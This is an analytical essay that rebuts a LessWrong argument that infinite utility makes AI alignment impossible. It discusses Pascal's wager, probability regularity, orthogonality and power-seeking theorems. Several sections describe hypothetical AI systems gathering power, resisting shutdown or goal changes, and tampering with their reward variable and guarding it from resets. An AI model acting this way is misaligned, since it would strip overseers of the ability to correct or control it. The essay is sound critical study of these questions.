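# Does the Possibility of Infinite Utility Make AI Alignment Impossible?

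## The argument from infinite utility to impossible alignment

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems whose goals lead them to act as their designers or users intend. Some people argue that this is impossible even in principle, based on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. They claim that a rational agent cannot rule out an outcome of infinite value, and that even a tiny chance of such an outcome outweighs everything else, so a rational AI system will pursue that chance whatever goals people gave it. The philosopher Blaise Pascal used the same core reasoning in the 17th century to argue for betting on God.

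The barest version of the argument about AI is *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*, a post of little more than a hundred words that Donatas Lučiūnas published on 19 March 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can reason about more or less any subject. Lučiūnas starts with a sentence from the forum's wiki article *Pascal's Mugging*: if an outcome with infinite utility is on offer, then however small its probability, "all actions which lead to that outcome will have to dominate the agent's behavior". He then cites two results from logic, Fitch's paradox of knowability and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, to support the claim that some truths may be unknowable. He argues that the proposition that an outcome with infinite utility exists may be true, false or unknowable, so its probability is greater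 than zero. He concludes that an agent that discovers this proposition "will become uncontrollable, alignment is impossible", and adds that discovering it does not seem too challenging. He ends with "Hopefully I'm wrong, please help me find a mistake."

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers need not represent money or pleasure. For example, a chess program's utility function might assign 1 to a win and 0 to a loss, regardless of anything else that happens in the world.

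An agent usually does not know which of several outcomes a choice will lead to. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The philosophers Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a coin bet. Heads pays $10, tails costs $1, and the bettor values every dollar equally. Taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected utility of 0. Standard decision theory tells an agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility, so the bettor should play, even though she has a 50% chance of losing a dollar.

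An ordinary prize adds less to a bet's expected value as it becomes less likely. A $1,000 prize adds $500 at a probability of one half, $1 at one in a thousand, and $0.001 at one in a million, which is too little to justify a $1 stake. Expected utility calculations normally give far-fetched possibilities little weight for this reason. Pascal's argument depends on an infinite prize, whose contribution stays infinite at any probability above zero.

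### Pascal's wager

Pascal's wager is the argument that any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss. Pascal left it in unfinished notes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the wager describes the modern version, which uses probabilities and utilities, as somewhat anachronistic. Hájek and Jackson present this version as a table with two choices and two ways the world might be, where p is the probability that God exists and f₁ to f₄ are finite numbers.

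| | God exists (probability p, above 0) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Do not wager for God | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |

The bottom row is p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which equals some finite number, f₄. The top row is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, and the question is why p × ∞ should still be infinite when p is tiny.

A finite prize with probability p contributes more than a finite number N to expected utility only if its utility exceeds N divided by p. If N is 100 and p is one in a million, the prize has to be worth more than 100 million. An infinite utility exceeds every finite number, so it exceeds N divided by p for every N and every p above zero. Its contribution is therefore infinite, and adding the finite term (1 − p) × f₁ doesn't change that. The total is infinite whether someone puts the odds at one in ten or one in a trillion.

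An infinite reward makes expected utility infinite unless its probability is exactly zero, since zero times infinity counts as zero in this calculation. Pascal's wager therefore needs a premise about probability as well as one about the reward. Hájek and Jackson give the wager three premises, all of which philosophers have disputed: the table of utilities, the claim that rationality requires assigning a positive probability to God's existence, and the rule that rationality requires maximising expected utility.

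### From the wager to an AI system

Lučiūnas's argument uses the calculation in Pascal's wager without the theology. He makes the connection clear in a companion post, *God vs AI scientifically*, where he writes that scientists may doubt that God exists but agree that it is possible, because any proposition is possible until someone disproves it. He then replaces Pascal's gambler with an AI system that has the goal people gave it but can also consider whether a more fundamental goal exists, one it ought to have and does not yet know. In his decision table, following the fundamental goal is the better choice even for an agent that does not know whether such a goal exists.

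Spelled out, the argument has five steps.

1. An infinite-utility outcome is possible, since nobody can prove that there is none.
2. Because such an outcome is possible, a rational agent must give it a probability above zero.
3. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite utility is infinite, so actions that might lead to the outcome outrank all actions with only finite stakes.
4. An agent that chooses in this way will gather power in order to find and reach the outcome, and people will not be able to control it.
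5. Steps 1 to 4 hold whatever goals the designers chose, so no choice of goals is safe and alignment is impossible.

Steps 1 and 2 concern what the agent believes, step 3 how it chooses, and step 4 what it does. Step 5 extends the result from one agent to all of them. The original post covers the first three steps in a few lines and then states the conclusion. Lučiūnas added the missing step in the comments when a reader pressed him: "Whatever goal you will provide, AGI will converge to Power Seeking". Power-seeking here means acquiring resources and options because they help with many different goals.

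Suppose engineers build a system to run a railway timetable, and it reasons its way through step 3. Punctual trains have finite utility, but searching for an outcome with infinite utility has infinite expected utility, so the search outweighs them. The system doesn't know what that outcome is or where to look, so it can only prepare in a general way, by acquiring computing power, money and knowledge. An operator who switched it off or rewrote its goals would end the search, so the system also has a reason to prevent that. The same would be true of a system built to fold laundry or cure malaria. In the companion post, Lučiūnas writes that pursuing an unknown goal starts with finding it, and that finding it is "basically Power Seeking".

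Step 1 has two possible meanings, as one commenter on the post noticed. It might mean that the agent's own utility function assigns infinite utility to some outcome the agent thinks possible, or that some outcome could be infinitely valuable by a standard nobody built into the agent. The timetable system's engineers presumably didn't assign infinite utility to any outcome, so the argument needs an outside standard to apply to that system. The companion post shows that Lučiūnas has one in mind. In a later post, *Alignment is not intelligent*, he leaves out infinity and argues only from uncertainty about future goals.

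### Alignment and control

The title of the 2023 post contains two different claims, one about alignment and one about control. An AI system is aligned if its goals lead it to act as its designers or users intend. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, an article on a Springer Nature website, uses much the same idea. It also questions whether general intelligence and robust alignment are compatible, but for reasons that do not involve infinities. Control is people's ability to stop, correct or redirect an AI system, whatever its goals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I consider alignment impossible(yes, literally and completely)* makes the same distinction, arguing that what a controlled AI wants does not matter because people can make it do what they want.

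Alignment and control can each exist without the other. A system that reliably did what its users would want would be aligned, but it would still be out of control if nobody could switch it off. Operators could also control a misaligned system, even one with murderous goals, if it ran on a sealed computer that they could unplug. Lučiūnas wrote in the comments that by "uncontrollable" he meant that alignment is impossible, which treats the two as the same. Yet in another comment he proposed running AGI only in fully isolated simulations as the one way to control it, in the hope of control without alignment. A critic under the same post also distinguished the two, saying that people care so much about aligning a superintelligence because they do not expect to be able to control it. In the five steps, the loss of control belongs to step 4 and the impossibility of alignment to step 5.

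In step 5, the designers choose a value specification, which is whatever fixes the goals an AI system acts on, whether people wrote it down or the system learned it in training. The argument's conclusion is that no value specification is safe. This is a much stronger claim than that the specifications people have tried so far are unsafe, or that a good one is hard to find.

### The version about bounded utility

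An obvious repair is to use a bounded utility function, whose values always stay between two fixed finite numbers. No outcome then has infinite utility, so step 3 has no infinite value to multiply. If the upper bound is 100, a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome imaginable adds at most 0.0001 to an option's expected utility, and the timetable system goes back to scheduling trains.

The 2023 post does not discuss this repair, but a defender of its conclusion could reply that bounded agents also go wrong, in other ways. People on LessWrong had worried about this long before. The forum's index of posts on Pascal's mugging, the finite version of the wager in which a vast promised payoff outweighs its tiny probability, includes a 2012 post titled "Pascal's Mugging for bounded utility functions". Philosophers have found a similar dilemma about fanaticism, the view that for any sure good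 and any tiny probability, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. Hájek and Jackson, in a survey of the work on fanaticism, conclude that accepting it and rejecting it both lead to problems.

The reply turns the original argument into a choice among three options. If designers allow infinite utilities, steps 1 to 4 apply. If they allow only finite utilities but set no upper limit, the agent is open to the mugging. If they set a limit, the agent has the faults of bounded agents. Every value specification takes one of these options, and each option has a problem, so no value specification works.

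This is the stronger form of the case because it does not depend entirely on utility being infinite, but it also needs more support. Someone can accept that infinite utility is conceivable, that it would dominate the decisions of an agent that maximises expected utility over it, and that bounded utility functions have faults of their own, without concluding that no safe specification exists. To reach that conclusion, she would have to show that the faults on every branch make a system unsafe and that no design avoids them.

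### What would count as a mistake

Lučiūnas asked for a refutation, but the response was mostly negative. LessWrong's index shows the post with a net vote score of −12 and 21 comments. One commenter said it contained more than one mistake but declined to list them. Another accused Lučiūnas of "playing very fast and loose with infinities". A third said that infinite utilities cause well-known problems for utility theory, and that these affect people who use the theory as much as AIs. Lučiūnas maintained his position and asked several critics whether they could prove that an infinite-utility outcome does not exist.

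The hundred-word post's score of −12 shows how forum readers judged it, but doesn't settle whether its reasoning is sound. The argument has five steps, each building on the ones before it, and it fails if any one of them is false. Someone who gave each step a 90 per cent chance of being true, granting the earlier ones, should give all five together only about a 59 per cent chance. Even if a step is false, the conclusion could still be true, though this argument would no longer support it. The critic who complained about the infinities made the same point: a bad argument that the sun will rise tomorrow doesn't mean that it won't.

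A counterexample would be a stronger objection, because Step 5 covers every value specification. A single capable system with safe goals would disprove it and show that at least one earlier step does not hold for that system. One commenter offered humans as an "existence proof" of this sort, arguing that they are general reasoners and that most would not exterminate the rest of humanity if they had the power. Lučiūnas replied that the analogy with humans is unreliable, and that countries and corporations behave well mostly because they lack power.

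Different steps call for different evidence. Whether "possible" implies "probability above zero" is a question for conceptual analysis and probability theory, and no experiment will settle it. Step 3 is a claim about what follows from a calculation, so theorems can confirm or refute it. Thought experiments test whether a rational agent must follow the rule behind the calculation. Steps 4 and 5 concern what agents do and which agents are possible. Relevant evidence for these includes worked-out agent designs and how language models and people behave when offered an enormous prize at very long odds.

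## Whether everything that cannot be ruled out deserves a probability

Lučiūnas bases steps 1 and 2, the argument's two claims about belief, on the idea that some truths may be unknowable. He draws this idea from Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fitch's paradox of knowability. Neither result supports the two steps in the way he intends, but a simpler version of his reasoning doesn't need either result.

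### What Gödel proved

Gödel's theorems are about formal systems, each consisting of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, specified so explicitly that a machine could check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic in it is incomplete. His second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

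According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the theorem concerns what one particular system can derive, and summing it up as "some truths cannot be proved" is a common misunderstanding. A statement that has no proof in one system has a trivial proof in another that includes it as an axiom. Adding the axiom would not convince anyone that the statement is true, but there is often a better way to know that it is. If a system is consistent, the unprovable sentence that Gödel constructed for it is true, so anyone with good reason to believe the system is consistent has good reason to believe the sentence.

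In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human mind could solve them by any method. He was inclined to deny that such problems exist, and he did not think his theorems had proved that there are unknowable truths, even in arithmetic.

The sentences Gödel constructed are also statements of number theory, whereas "An outcome with infinite utility exists" is not, and Lučiūnas offers no formal system in which it could be a sentence. Not every formal theory is incomplete; logicians have shown that the standard first-order theory of Euclidean geometry is complete. The philosopher Hintikka, in a passage reproduced in *Gödel's Theorem*, wrote that the result "casts absolutely no shadow on the notion of truth". On his account, Gödel showed only that no Turing machine, an idealised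 computer, can list all the truths of arithmetic. Others have tried to use the theorems to support mysticism or the existence of God, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes some of these attempts to the same mistake about absolute unprovability.

### What Fitch proved

The logician Frederic Fitch's result is a better choice for Lučiūnas, because it does show that some truths are unknowable. Fitch published it in 1963, after Alonzo Church, one of the founders of computer science, had sent him the proof as an anonymous referee in 1945.

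The proof assumes only that there is at least one truth nobody ever knows. Suppose a certain oak had an even number of leaves on a certain day in 1700, and nobody ever finds this out. Then the statement "the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true. Anyone who knew this statement would have to know both halves of it. But if somebody knew the first half, the second half would be false, and nobody can know a falsehood. So nobody can know the whole statement.

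The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) reports no consensus on whether the proof contains an error. Even if it doesn't, the unknowable truth it produces is a compound statement that joins a fact to everyone's ignorance of it. The fact itself, the number of leaves, was knowable, since somebody could have counted them. A parallel statement about infinite utility would be "there is an infinite-utility outcome, and nobody ever knows that there is." This is an unknowable truth only if there is such an outcome, which is what is in question.

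Fitch published the proof to protect a definition of value. On that definition, roughly, something is valuable to a person if there is some truth such that she would desire the thing if she knew that truth. Unknowable truths would have made the definition trivial, so Fitch restricted it to truths that can be known. Lučiūnas instead uses the proof to allow for a value that nobody may be able to know about.

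### From some truths to this sentence

Even if some truths are unknowable, it doesn't follow that any particular sentence may be one of them. Similarly, there is a prime between 90 and 100, but that is no reason to think that 91 may be prime, and in fact it is 7 times 13. Showing that a particular sentence may be an unknowable truth requires a reason that concerns that sentence.

Lučiūnas also lists "unknowable" next to "true" and "false", as if it were a third way for the proposition to turn out. But an unknowable truth is still true, and whether anyone can find out about it is separate from how likely it is. If a proposition deserves a probability just because it hasn't been refuted, then so do "no outcome has infinite utility" and "gathering power forfeits an infinite utility", and the agent has several infinite stakes that favor conflicting actions.

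The simpler version of the argument, which leaves out the logic, is that nobody has ruled out an infinite-utility outcome, so it is possible, and so it has some probability. This version is much harder to dismiss, and most people probably find it natural, but it depends on what "possible" means.

### What "possible" means

Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. A train that travels faster than light is logically possible but, as far as physicists can tell, not physically possible. People also call something possible when they mean only that nothing they know rules it out.

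Something can be possible for all anyone knows and still be logically impossible. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, and mathematicians don't yet know which. Hájek and Jackson hold that nobody should be certain either way. So a rational person can give a positive probability to something that could never have been true.

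In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) accommodates this with the idea of an agent's doxastic possibilities, the scenarios that the agent is not certain are false. Some of them may be metaphysically impossible, perhaps even contradictory. Whether a rational agent must also treat everything that is possible in some other sense as a live possibility is a separate question for him.

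Lučiūnas's appeal to the absence of a disproof shows, at most, that an infinite-utility outcome is possible for all he knows. When a commenter on *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* called infinite value an assumption and compared it to dividing by zero, Lučiūnas asked why it should be logically impossible. He then pointed out that scientists do not dismiss the possibility of an infinite universe, which is a point about physical possibility. Showing that something is possible in one of these senses doesn't establish the others, and none of them yields a probability without a further principle.

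### The case for regularity

That further principle is regularity, which requires every possibility to have a probability above zero. In Easwaran's formulation, a rational agent gives probability zero only to what her beliefs rule out.

The most persuasive argument for it concerns learning. Suppose an AI system gives a hypothesis a probability of one in a million and then observes something that is 1,000 times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The standard rule for updating beliefs raises the probability to about one in a thousand. A second, independent observation of the same strength raises it to about one half. If the system had started at zero, it would still be at zero after a thousand such observations. The rule sets the new probability of a hypothesis A, after learning B, at

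P(A given B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B),

and if P(A) is zero then P(A and B) is zero as well. The philosopher David Lewis objected that an agent like this would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions whatever the evidence for them. He also pointed out that the formula breaks down if the agent learns something to which it had given probability zero, because it then has to divide by zero.

Easwaran replies that conditional probability need not be defined by this ratio. Karl Popper and others treated it as a basic notion, so it can have a value even when P(B) is zero. For example, if a dart lands at random on a round board, the probability that it lands exactly on the vertical line through the centre is zero, and so is the probability that it lands on the upper half of that line. Someone who learns that it landed on the line should raise the probability of the upper half from zero to one half.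 If people can learn facts this exact, a probability of zero need not be permanent. If they can't, Easwaran argues, it isn't stubborn to refuse to believe such facts, since no evidence for them could ever arrive.

I think Lewis's warning is still good engineering advice for ordinary questions, despite this reply. A system that gave zero probability to a new disease, or to an infinite universe, would have a serious fault, because ordinary observations could never change that probability. But the advice is weakest in the case Lučiūnas's argument depends on. He suggests that we may be unable to know whether an infinite-utility outcome exists. If that means no evidence could ever bear on the question, an agent that gives such an outcome zero probability doesn't miss anything it could have learned.

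### The case against regularity

The main objection also comes from the dart example. Suppose every exact point on the board is equally likely, and each has a probability of one in a thousand. Then 1,001 points together would have a probability above 1, which is impossible. The same problem arises for any positive probability, however small, so each point must have probability zero. Yet the dart lands on one of them. Hájek and Jackson give the physical example of a radium atom, which has zero probability of decaying at exactly noon but could decay then. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* (Parker 2012) makes the general point that in standard probability theory, probability zero is not the same as impossibility.

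These cases show that, in standard mathematics, a possible outcome can have probability zero. They don't show that an infinite-utility outcome should get zero. Each point on the board gets zero because there are so many points and none is favoured. An agent comparing possible goals could instead favour simple ones, giving them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all above zero. So the agent can give an infinite-utility outcome a positive probability, but standard mathematics doesn't require it to do so just because the outcome is possible.

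Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to save regularity with infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Each point on the dartboard could then have an infinitesimal probability. This proposal is disputed. Pruss (2012), in *cardinality and bayesian regularity*, argues that any system of numbers chosen for probabilities will fail to give regular probabilities to a large enough collection of possibilities. Hofweber (2018), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, replies that such arguments rest on a misconception about the role of numbers in measuring probability, and that a regular measure exists for a collection of any size. Parker objects on different grounds that merely shifting or rotating a set of outcomes can change its regular probability.

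Even if infinitesimal probabilities could rescue regularity, they would create a problem for the argument about AI. If an outcome's utility is some infinite number H and its probability is the infinitesimal 1/H, its contribution to expected utility is 1, so it doesn't dominate the calculation. The result depends on which infinite and infinitesimal numbers are used, and Lučiūnas gives no reason for choosing one pair over another.

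An agent may also lack a precise probability. Most people could not honestly say that the probability of a neighbour having a can of tuna in the pantry is 0.6432. Hájek and Jackson describe how a range can represent this uncertainty, and Hájek has argued that Pascal's wager fails if the range for God's existence may include zero. Defenders of regularity answer that the range must stop just above zero, perhaps at an infinitesimal, which brings back the earlier dispute. Or the agent may have no probability for the proposition at all. Pascal wrote that reason can decide nothing about God's existence, and someone who takes that literally has no probability to multiply by infinity.

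### The undefined term

One of Lučiūnas's critics objected to the proposition itself, arguing that nobody can calculate with "outcome with infinite utility" because the probability of an undefined term is undefined. The proposition might be true, false or unknowable, he said, but "it may also simply be nonsense". Lučiūnas asked whether the critic could prove that it was nonsense, and said that otherwise its probability lay between 0 and 1.

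This reply gets the order wrong, because a claim has to be specified before anyone can give it a probability. Nobody can give odds on "the number 7 is heavier than Tuesday", even if nobody can prove it meaningless. An agent can be unsure whether a phrase has a meaning, and can give a probability to its having one. But that probability is about language, and the agent would still need to know what the phrase meant before acting on it.

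The critic's objection is too strong if it means that infinite utility could never make sense. Mathematicians have number systems with infinite elements, and philosophers use them to write down versions of Pascal's wager. The comparison with dividing by zero is fairer. Division by zero is undefined under the ordinary rules of arithmetic, and anyone who wants to define it must specify new rules. Infinite utility is in much the same position, because the classical versions of expected utility theory exclude it.

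They do so through an axiom called continuity. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, and is offered a gamble between the holiday and nothing. Continuity requires that, at some chance of winning the holiday, she finds the gamble exactly as good as the dollar. Hájek and Jackson point out that no such chance exists if the prize is salvation with infinite utility. She prefers the gamble at every chance above zero, but prefers the dollar at zero. A theorist can give up continuity to allow this, but must then supply another theory, so Lučiūnas cannot simply rely on the authority of the standard one.

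### Who has to prove what

Lučiūnas's demand for a disproof puts the burden of proof on his critics. A similar post on the European Commission's Futurium site, *AGI is impossible to control*, argues that people who assume there is no objective "ought" are themselves arguing from ignorance, since nobody knows whether there is one. It says an AI system would reason that there might be threats it doesn't know about, and conclude that it must find and eliminate them. A commenter, Kristijonas Cyras, called this last step a non sequitur, but noted that it resembles a familiar worry about machines protecting themselves to carry out their goals.

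A critic of the impossibility argument doesn't have to claim to be certain that no objective value exists. Anyone who did would need to argue for that strong claim, and the charge of arguing from ignorance would be fair against them. Lučiūnas says that every rational agent must assign a positive probability, and that alignment is therefore impossible for all of them. The critic only needs to show that a rational agent may do something else, such as withhold a probability until the claim has a clear meaning, even if nobody has disproved it. As the critic who objected to the undefined term complained, Lučiūnas answered objections to his reasoning by pointing out that nobody had proved his conclusion false.

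It would still be unwise to build an AI system that is certain there are no infinities. A cautious designer could grant many of Lučiūnas's points, provided they were definite claims about the world.

### Infinite worlds and infinite utility

Utility only represents an agent's preferences, so saying that an outcome has infinite utility means, roughly, that the agent would choose any chance of it, however small, over any ordinary good for certain. The same outcome may have infinite utility for one agent and none for another, so the question "does an outcome with infinite utility exist?" is incomplete unless it specifies the agent.

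Whether the universe is infinite and whether a life could continue without end are questions of fact. The answers don't depend on what anyone wants, and astronomers can look for evidence about the universe's size. But how much an endless life is worth to an agent depends on the agent's utility function. If every year adds 1 to the total, the total grows without limit. If the first year adds 1 and each later year adds 1 per cent less than the year before, the endless life is worth 100. A chess program whose utility depends only on winning would give an endless life no value, and an agent that hated living would give it negative value.

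Lučiūnas's point about the infinite universe therefore supports less than he wants. It may well be reasonable to give an infinite universe a substantial probability. The chess program could do so, and even learn a great deal of cosmology, and a win would still be worth 1 and a loss 0. One commenter on *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* said that he could conceive of outcomes that were infinitely good or bad by his own preferences, but that an extremely capable mind need not care about them. Lučiūnas could answer that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that its utility function was incomplete, but this is a claim about what agents must value, which no fact about the size of the universe establishes.

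The first two steps do hold for some agents. If designers tell a system to add up happiness across all lives, with no limit and no discount, then an endless happy life has infinite utility by that system's own standard. If the system also considers such a life possible and gives it an ordinary positive probability, it can do the calculation in step 3. The designers of the timetable system can avoid this by giving it a utility function that counts punctual trains on tomorrow's timetable, which lists a finite number of trains. The system can then give endless lives and infinite worlds whatever probability the evidence supports.

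## Whether an agent must care about values it has not been given

Lučiūnas would answer that a truly intelligent timetable system would do more than count punctual trains. It would notice that its goals might be incomplete or might change, and it would prepare for goals it doesn't have yet. This premise lets his argument apply whatever values the designers specify. Without it, the argument covers only systems whose designers gave them a dangerous goal.

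### Preparing for unknown goals

Lučiūnas defends the premise in *Alignment is not intelligent*, which is mostly a dialogue between him and Claude, an Anthropic language model. He argues against the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence can have more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else.

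Lučiūnas starts with an intelligence that has no goal. He thinks it would reason that it may have a preference later, and so should choose actions that prepare it for as many preferences as possible, which means gathering power. He thinks an agent that already has a goal would reach the same conclusion, because it can't be certain that its goal will last. He says that preparing for every goal gives good results in many more futures than pursuing the current goal, which does so in only one.

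A commenter objected that the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover minds without goals. Near the start of the dialogue, Claude had raised a more serious problem and then dropped it. Claude asked why an intelligence with no goals would care about the preferences it may have later. Lučiūnas replied that this concern arises from uncertainty about the future, which is undeniable. But uncertainty alone doesn't rank any options. People don't know whether a given beach has an odd or even number of pebbles, and they do nothing about it because nothing they care about depends on the answer.

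Claude ended by telling Lučiūnas that he had convinced it. I would give this little weight because, as his main opponent in the comments remarked, people can convince language models of a lot of things if they push hard enough.

Lučiūnas accuses that opponent of assuming that all value is already known. He says a more intelligent agent would use three categories: valuable, not valuable and unknown. In his example, a traveller with limited space in her backpack finds a mysterious object. If it is small, she should probably take it, since it may prove useful and she will learn whether it does.

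The traveller's choice is sensible, but she already has ends and doesn't know whether the object will serve them. Every agent faces this kind of uncertainty about means, and the orthogonality thesis allows for it. By contrast, an agent whose final goal is to maximize the number of cups can value a world full of paperclips by the number of cups in it, so no outcome is left in the "unknown" category. For an agent's final goals to have unknown parts, some further fact would have to settle them, and something in the agent would have to make that fact matter to it. Designers can build an agent like that, but an agent doesn't become one just by getting more intelligent.

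### The cup maker on New Year's Eve

Lučiūnas illustrates his premise with a thought experiment. An agent has the final goal of producing cups, and it knows that on New Year's Eve this goal will change to producing paperclips. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory, which begins production six hours after the agent starts it. Lučiūnas asks when the agent will start the factory.

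Lučiūnas's opponent answered that the agent doesn't care, because the starting time makes no difference to cup production. Lučiūnas asked three chatbots the question. ChatGPT and Gemini chose 18:00 on 31 December, and Claude chose midnight. He took their answers as a sign that his opponent's view was questionable.

Suppose the factory makes 100 paperclips an hour.

| Factory started | Change in number of cups | Paperclips by 06:00 on 1 January |
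|---|---|---|
| 12:00 on 31 December | 0 | 1,200 |
| 18:00 on 31 December | 0 | 600 |
| 00:00 on 1 January | 0 | 0 |

An agent that ranks options by cups is indifferent between the three rows, while one that ranks them by total paperclips should start the factory immediately. The popular answer of 18:00 suits only an agent that wants paperclips made after midnight and places no value on earlier ones.

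The opponent asked Lučiūnas to think about the actual program. If the code compares options by the number of cups and breaks ties at random, the agent starts the paperclip factory at a random time. If someone replaces the code at midnight with code that counts paperclips, the agent starts the factory then, unless it is already running. The options tie because, in this example, starting the factory doesn't reduce the number of cups. If starting it used electricity that could have fired one more cup, the agent would wait until midnight to start it, however many paperclips were lost by waiting.

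Lučiūnas thinks it is more intelligent for an agent to judge outcomes by its future utility function. His opponent had already offered a case that makes this hard to accept. A kind man knows there is a 1 per cent chance that a genetic disorder will turn him into a violent psychopath. On Lučiūnas's view, the man should help people now but also keep notes on their weaknesses and where they live, in case he later wants to torture them. The opponent thought such a man would more likely avoid collecting the notes and warn people about himself. Lučiūnas replied that it would be reasonable for the man to try to stop himself, but also to order torture equipment in case he failed.

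People sometimes prepare for tastes they don't have yet. Someone who hates chocolate, but knows she will love it tomorrow, may well buy some today. As the opponent pointed out, she does this because she already wants to enjoy herself tomorrow. Her final goal stays the same, and only the means to it change.

### Maximising a variable

The opponent suspected that Lučiūnas was imagining a different agent, one that stores a variable called "utility" in its memory and chooses whatever it predicts will make that variable highest. For this agent, the change at midnight only alters how the number is calculated, so it makes sense to prepare for paperclips. But even in December, this agent wanted a high number rather than cups.

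Running a factory is an indirect way for an agent to get a high reward number. If the agent can reach its own memory, it can write in the largest number that fits, and no quantity of cups or paperclips will produce a higher one. This is reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the signal that is supposed to measure its success. Such an agent would also have a reason to guard its memory against anyone who might reset the number. Lučiūnas's fear of losing control applies well to this kind of agent.

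There is some reason to take such agents seriously. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that most leading AI systems undergo some form of reinforcement learning, which trains them to score well on a reward function that people specify. Systems that play video games often find exploits, and some have moved in circles indefinitely because that earned rewards. Those systems exploited a badly chosen score rather than overwriting it, but they show that training can produce behaviour that raises the score without serving its purpose.

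Wanting a high number in a variable is just one more final goal. Designers should try hard to avoid creating an agent with that goal, and they may fail, but the existence of such an agent doesn't show that a cup maker is impossible or stupid. Lučiūnas insists that the cup maker's algorithm "is not intelligent", because a smarter agent would notice that some unknown thing might be much more important than cups. The cup maker can agree that something might matter more than cups to somebody else, but nothing does by its own standard, so the objection works only if the agent already cares about some other standard.

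None of this makes the cup maker safe. It can predict that a cup-making successor will make more cups than a paperclip-making one, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its ends, because the goal is no longer one of its ends. That seems right about the agent after midnight, but less convincing about the agent at noon, which still wants cups and can predict that the change will mean fewer of them. The argument doesn't help Lučiūnas even if it is right, because an agent could abandon a goal without being irrational and still have no reason to serve the next goal in advance.

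### What power is good for

In the dialogue with Claude, Lučiūnas says that more power always gives an agent more options, and that this is probably provable by definition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves something close to it. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and considers an agent whose utility function is drawn at random, without favouring any outcome over another. If one choice keeps open everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to take the first.

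The randomness in this model represents our ignorance of the agent's goals. The agent knows its goals, and Tarsney assumes the agent is certain they won't change. His theorem therefore helps people predict the behaviour of an agent they know little about. It doesn't show that an agent will gather power because it doubts its own goals.

Tarsney also shows that many options can't be ranked by power in a way that predicts what such an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two powers. The power to veto lets it rule out one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. The power to promote lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and get each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from promotion. An agent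 that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from promotion. The first agent prefers the veto and the second prefers promotion, so nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Lučiūnas's conclusion is more plausible when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney thinks most agents that maximise expected utility would find this tempting, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power would seriously set back their goals. If the timetable system can already run nearly every train on time, for example, it has very little to gain from a bid for world domination, which could easily disrupt the trains.

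### Limited intelligence

In the dialogue, Claude suggests an intelligence with a built-in limit on how far ahead it plans, so that it never considers the goals it might have later. Lučiūnas replies, "I agree, this could be a solution," but adds that this would be a limited intelligence, and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore still wrong.

He has a point if the limit stops the system from understanding the distant future. A system that couldn't foresee next month would be worse at many tasks. But a system can predict distant events without giving them any weight in its choices. It might accurately forecast harvests for the year 2100 when someone asks, and still choose its own actions only by how well they serve today's users. Such a system does not seem to lack any understanding. Whether engineers can build such systems, and how they go wrong, are separate questions about agent design.

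If "full intelligence" includes a disposition to prepare for unknown goals, then every fully intelligent agent prepares for them by definition. The same definition counts the cup maker as unintelligent however well it makes cups. In Bostrom's thesis, "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. Lučiūnas can define the word his own way, but then his conclusion covers only the systems that fit his definition. Engineers who want a safe and very capable system could build one that doesn't fit it, and he has just agreed that this could work.

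### Whether a superintelligence would discover what is good

A more promising defence of the premise starts from moral realism, the view that some things are objectively good or bad. If that is true, an AI system far more intelligent than any human might discover what is good and pursue it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values "regardless of whether this is what human designers want".

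Dung examines Häggström's version of this argument, which has three premises: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent did so for internalism. Dung warns that these figures do not show how many philosophers hold both views, and that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

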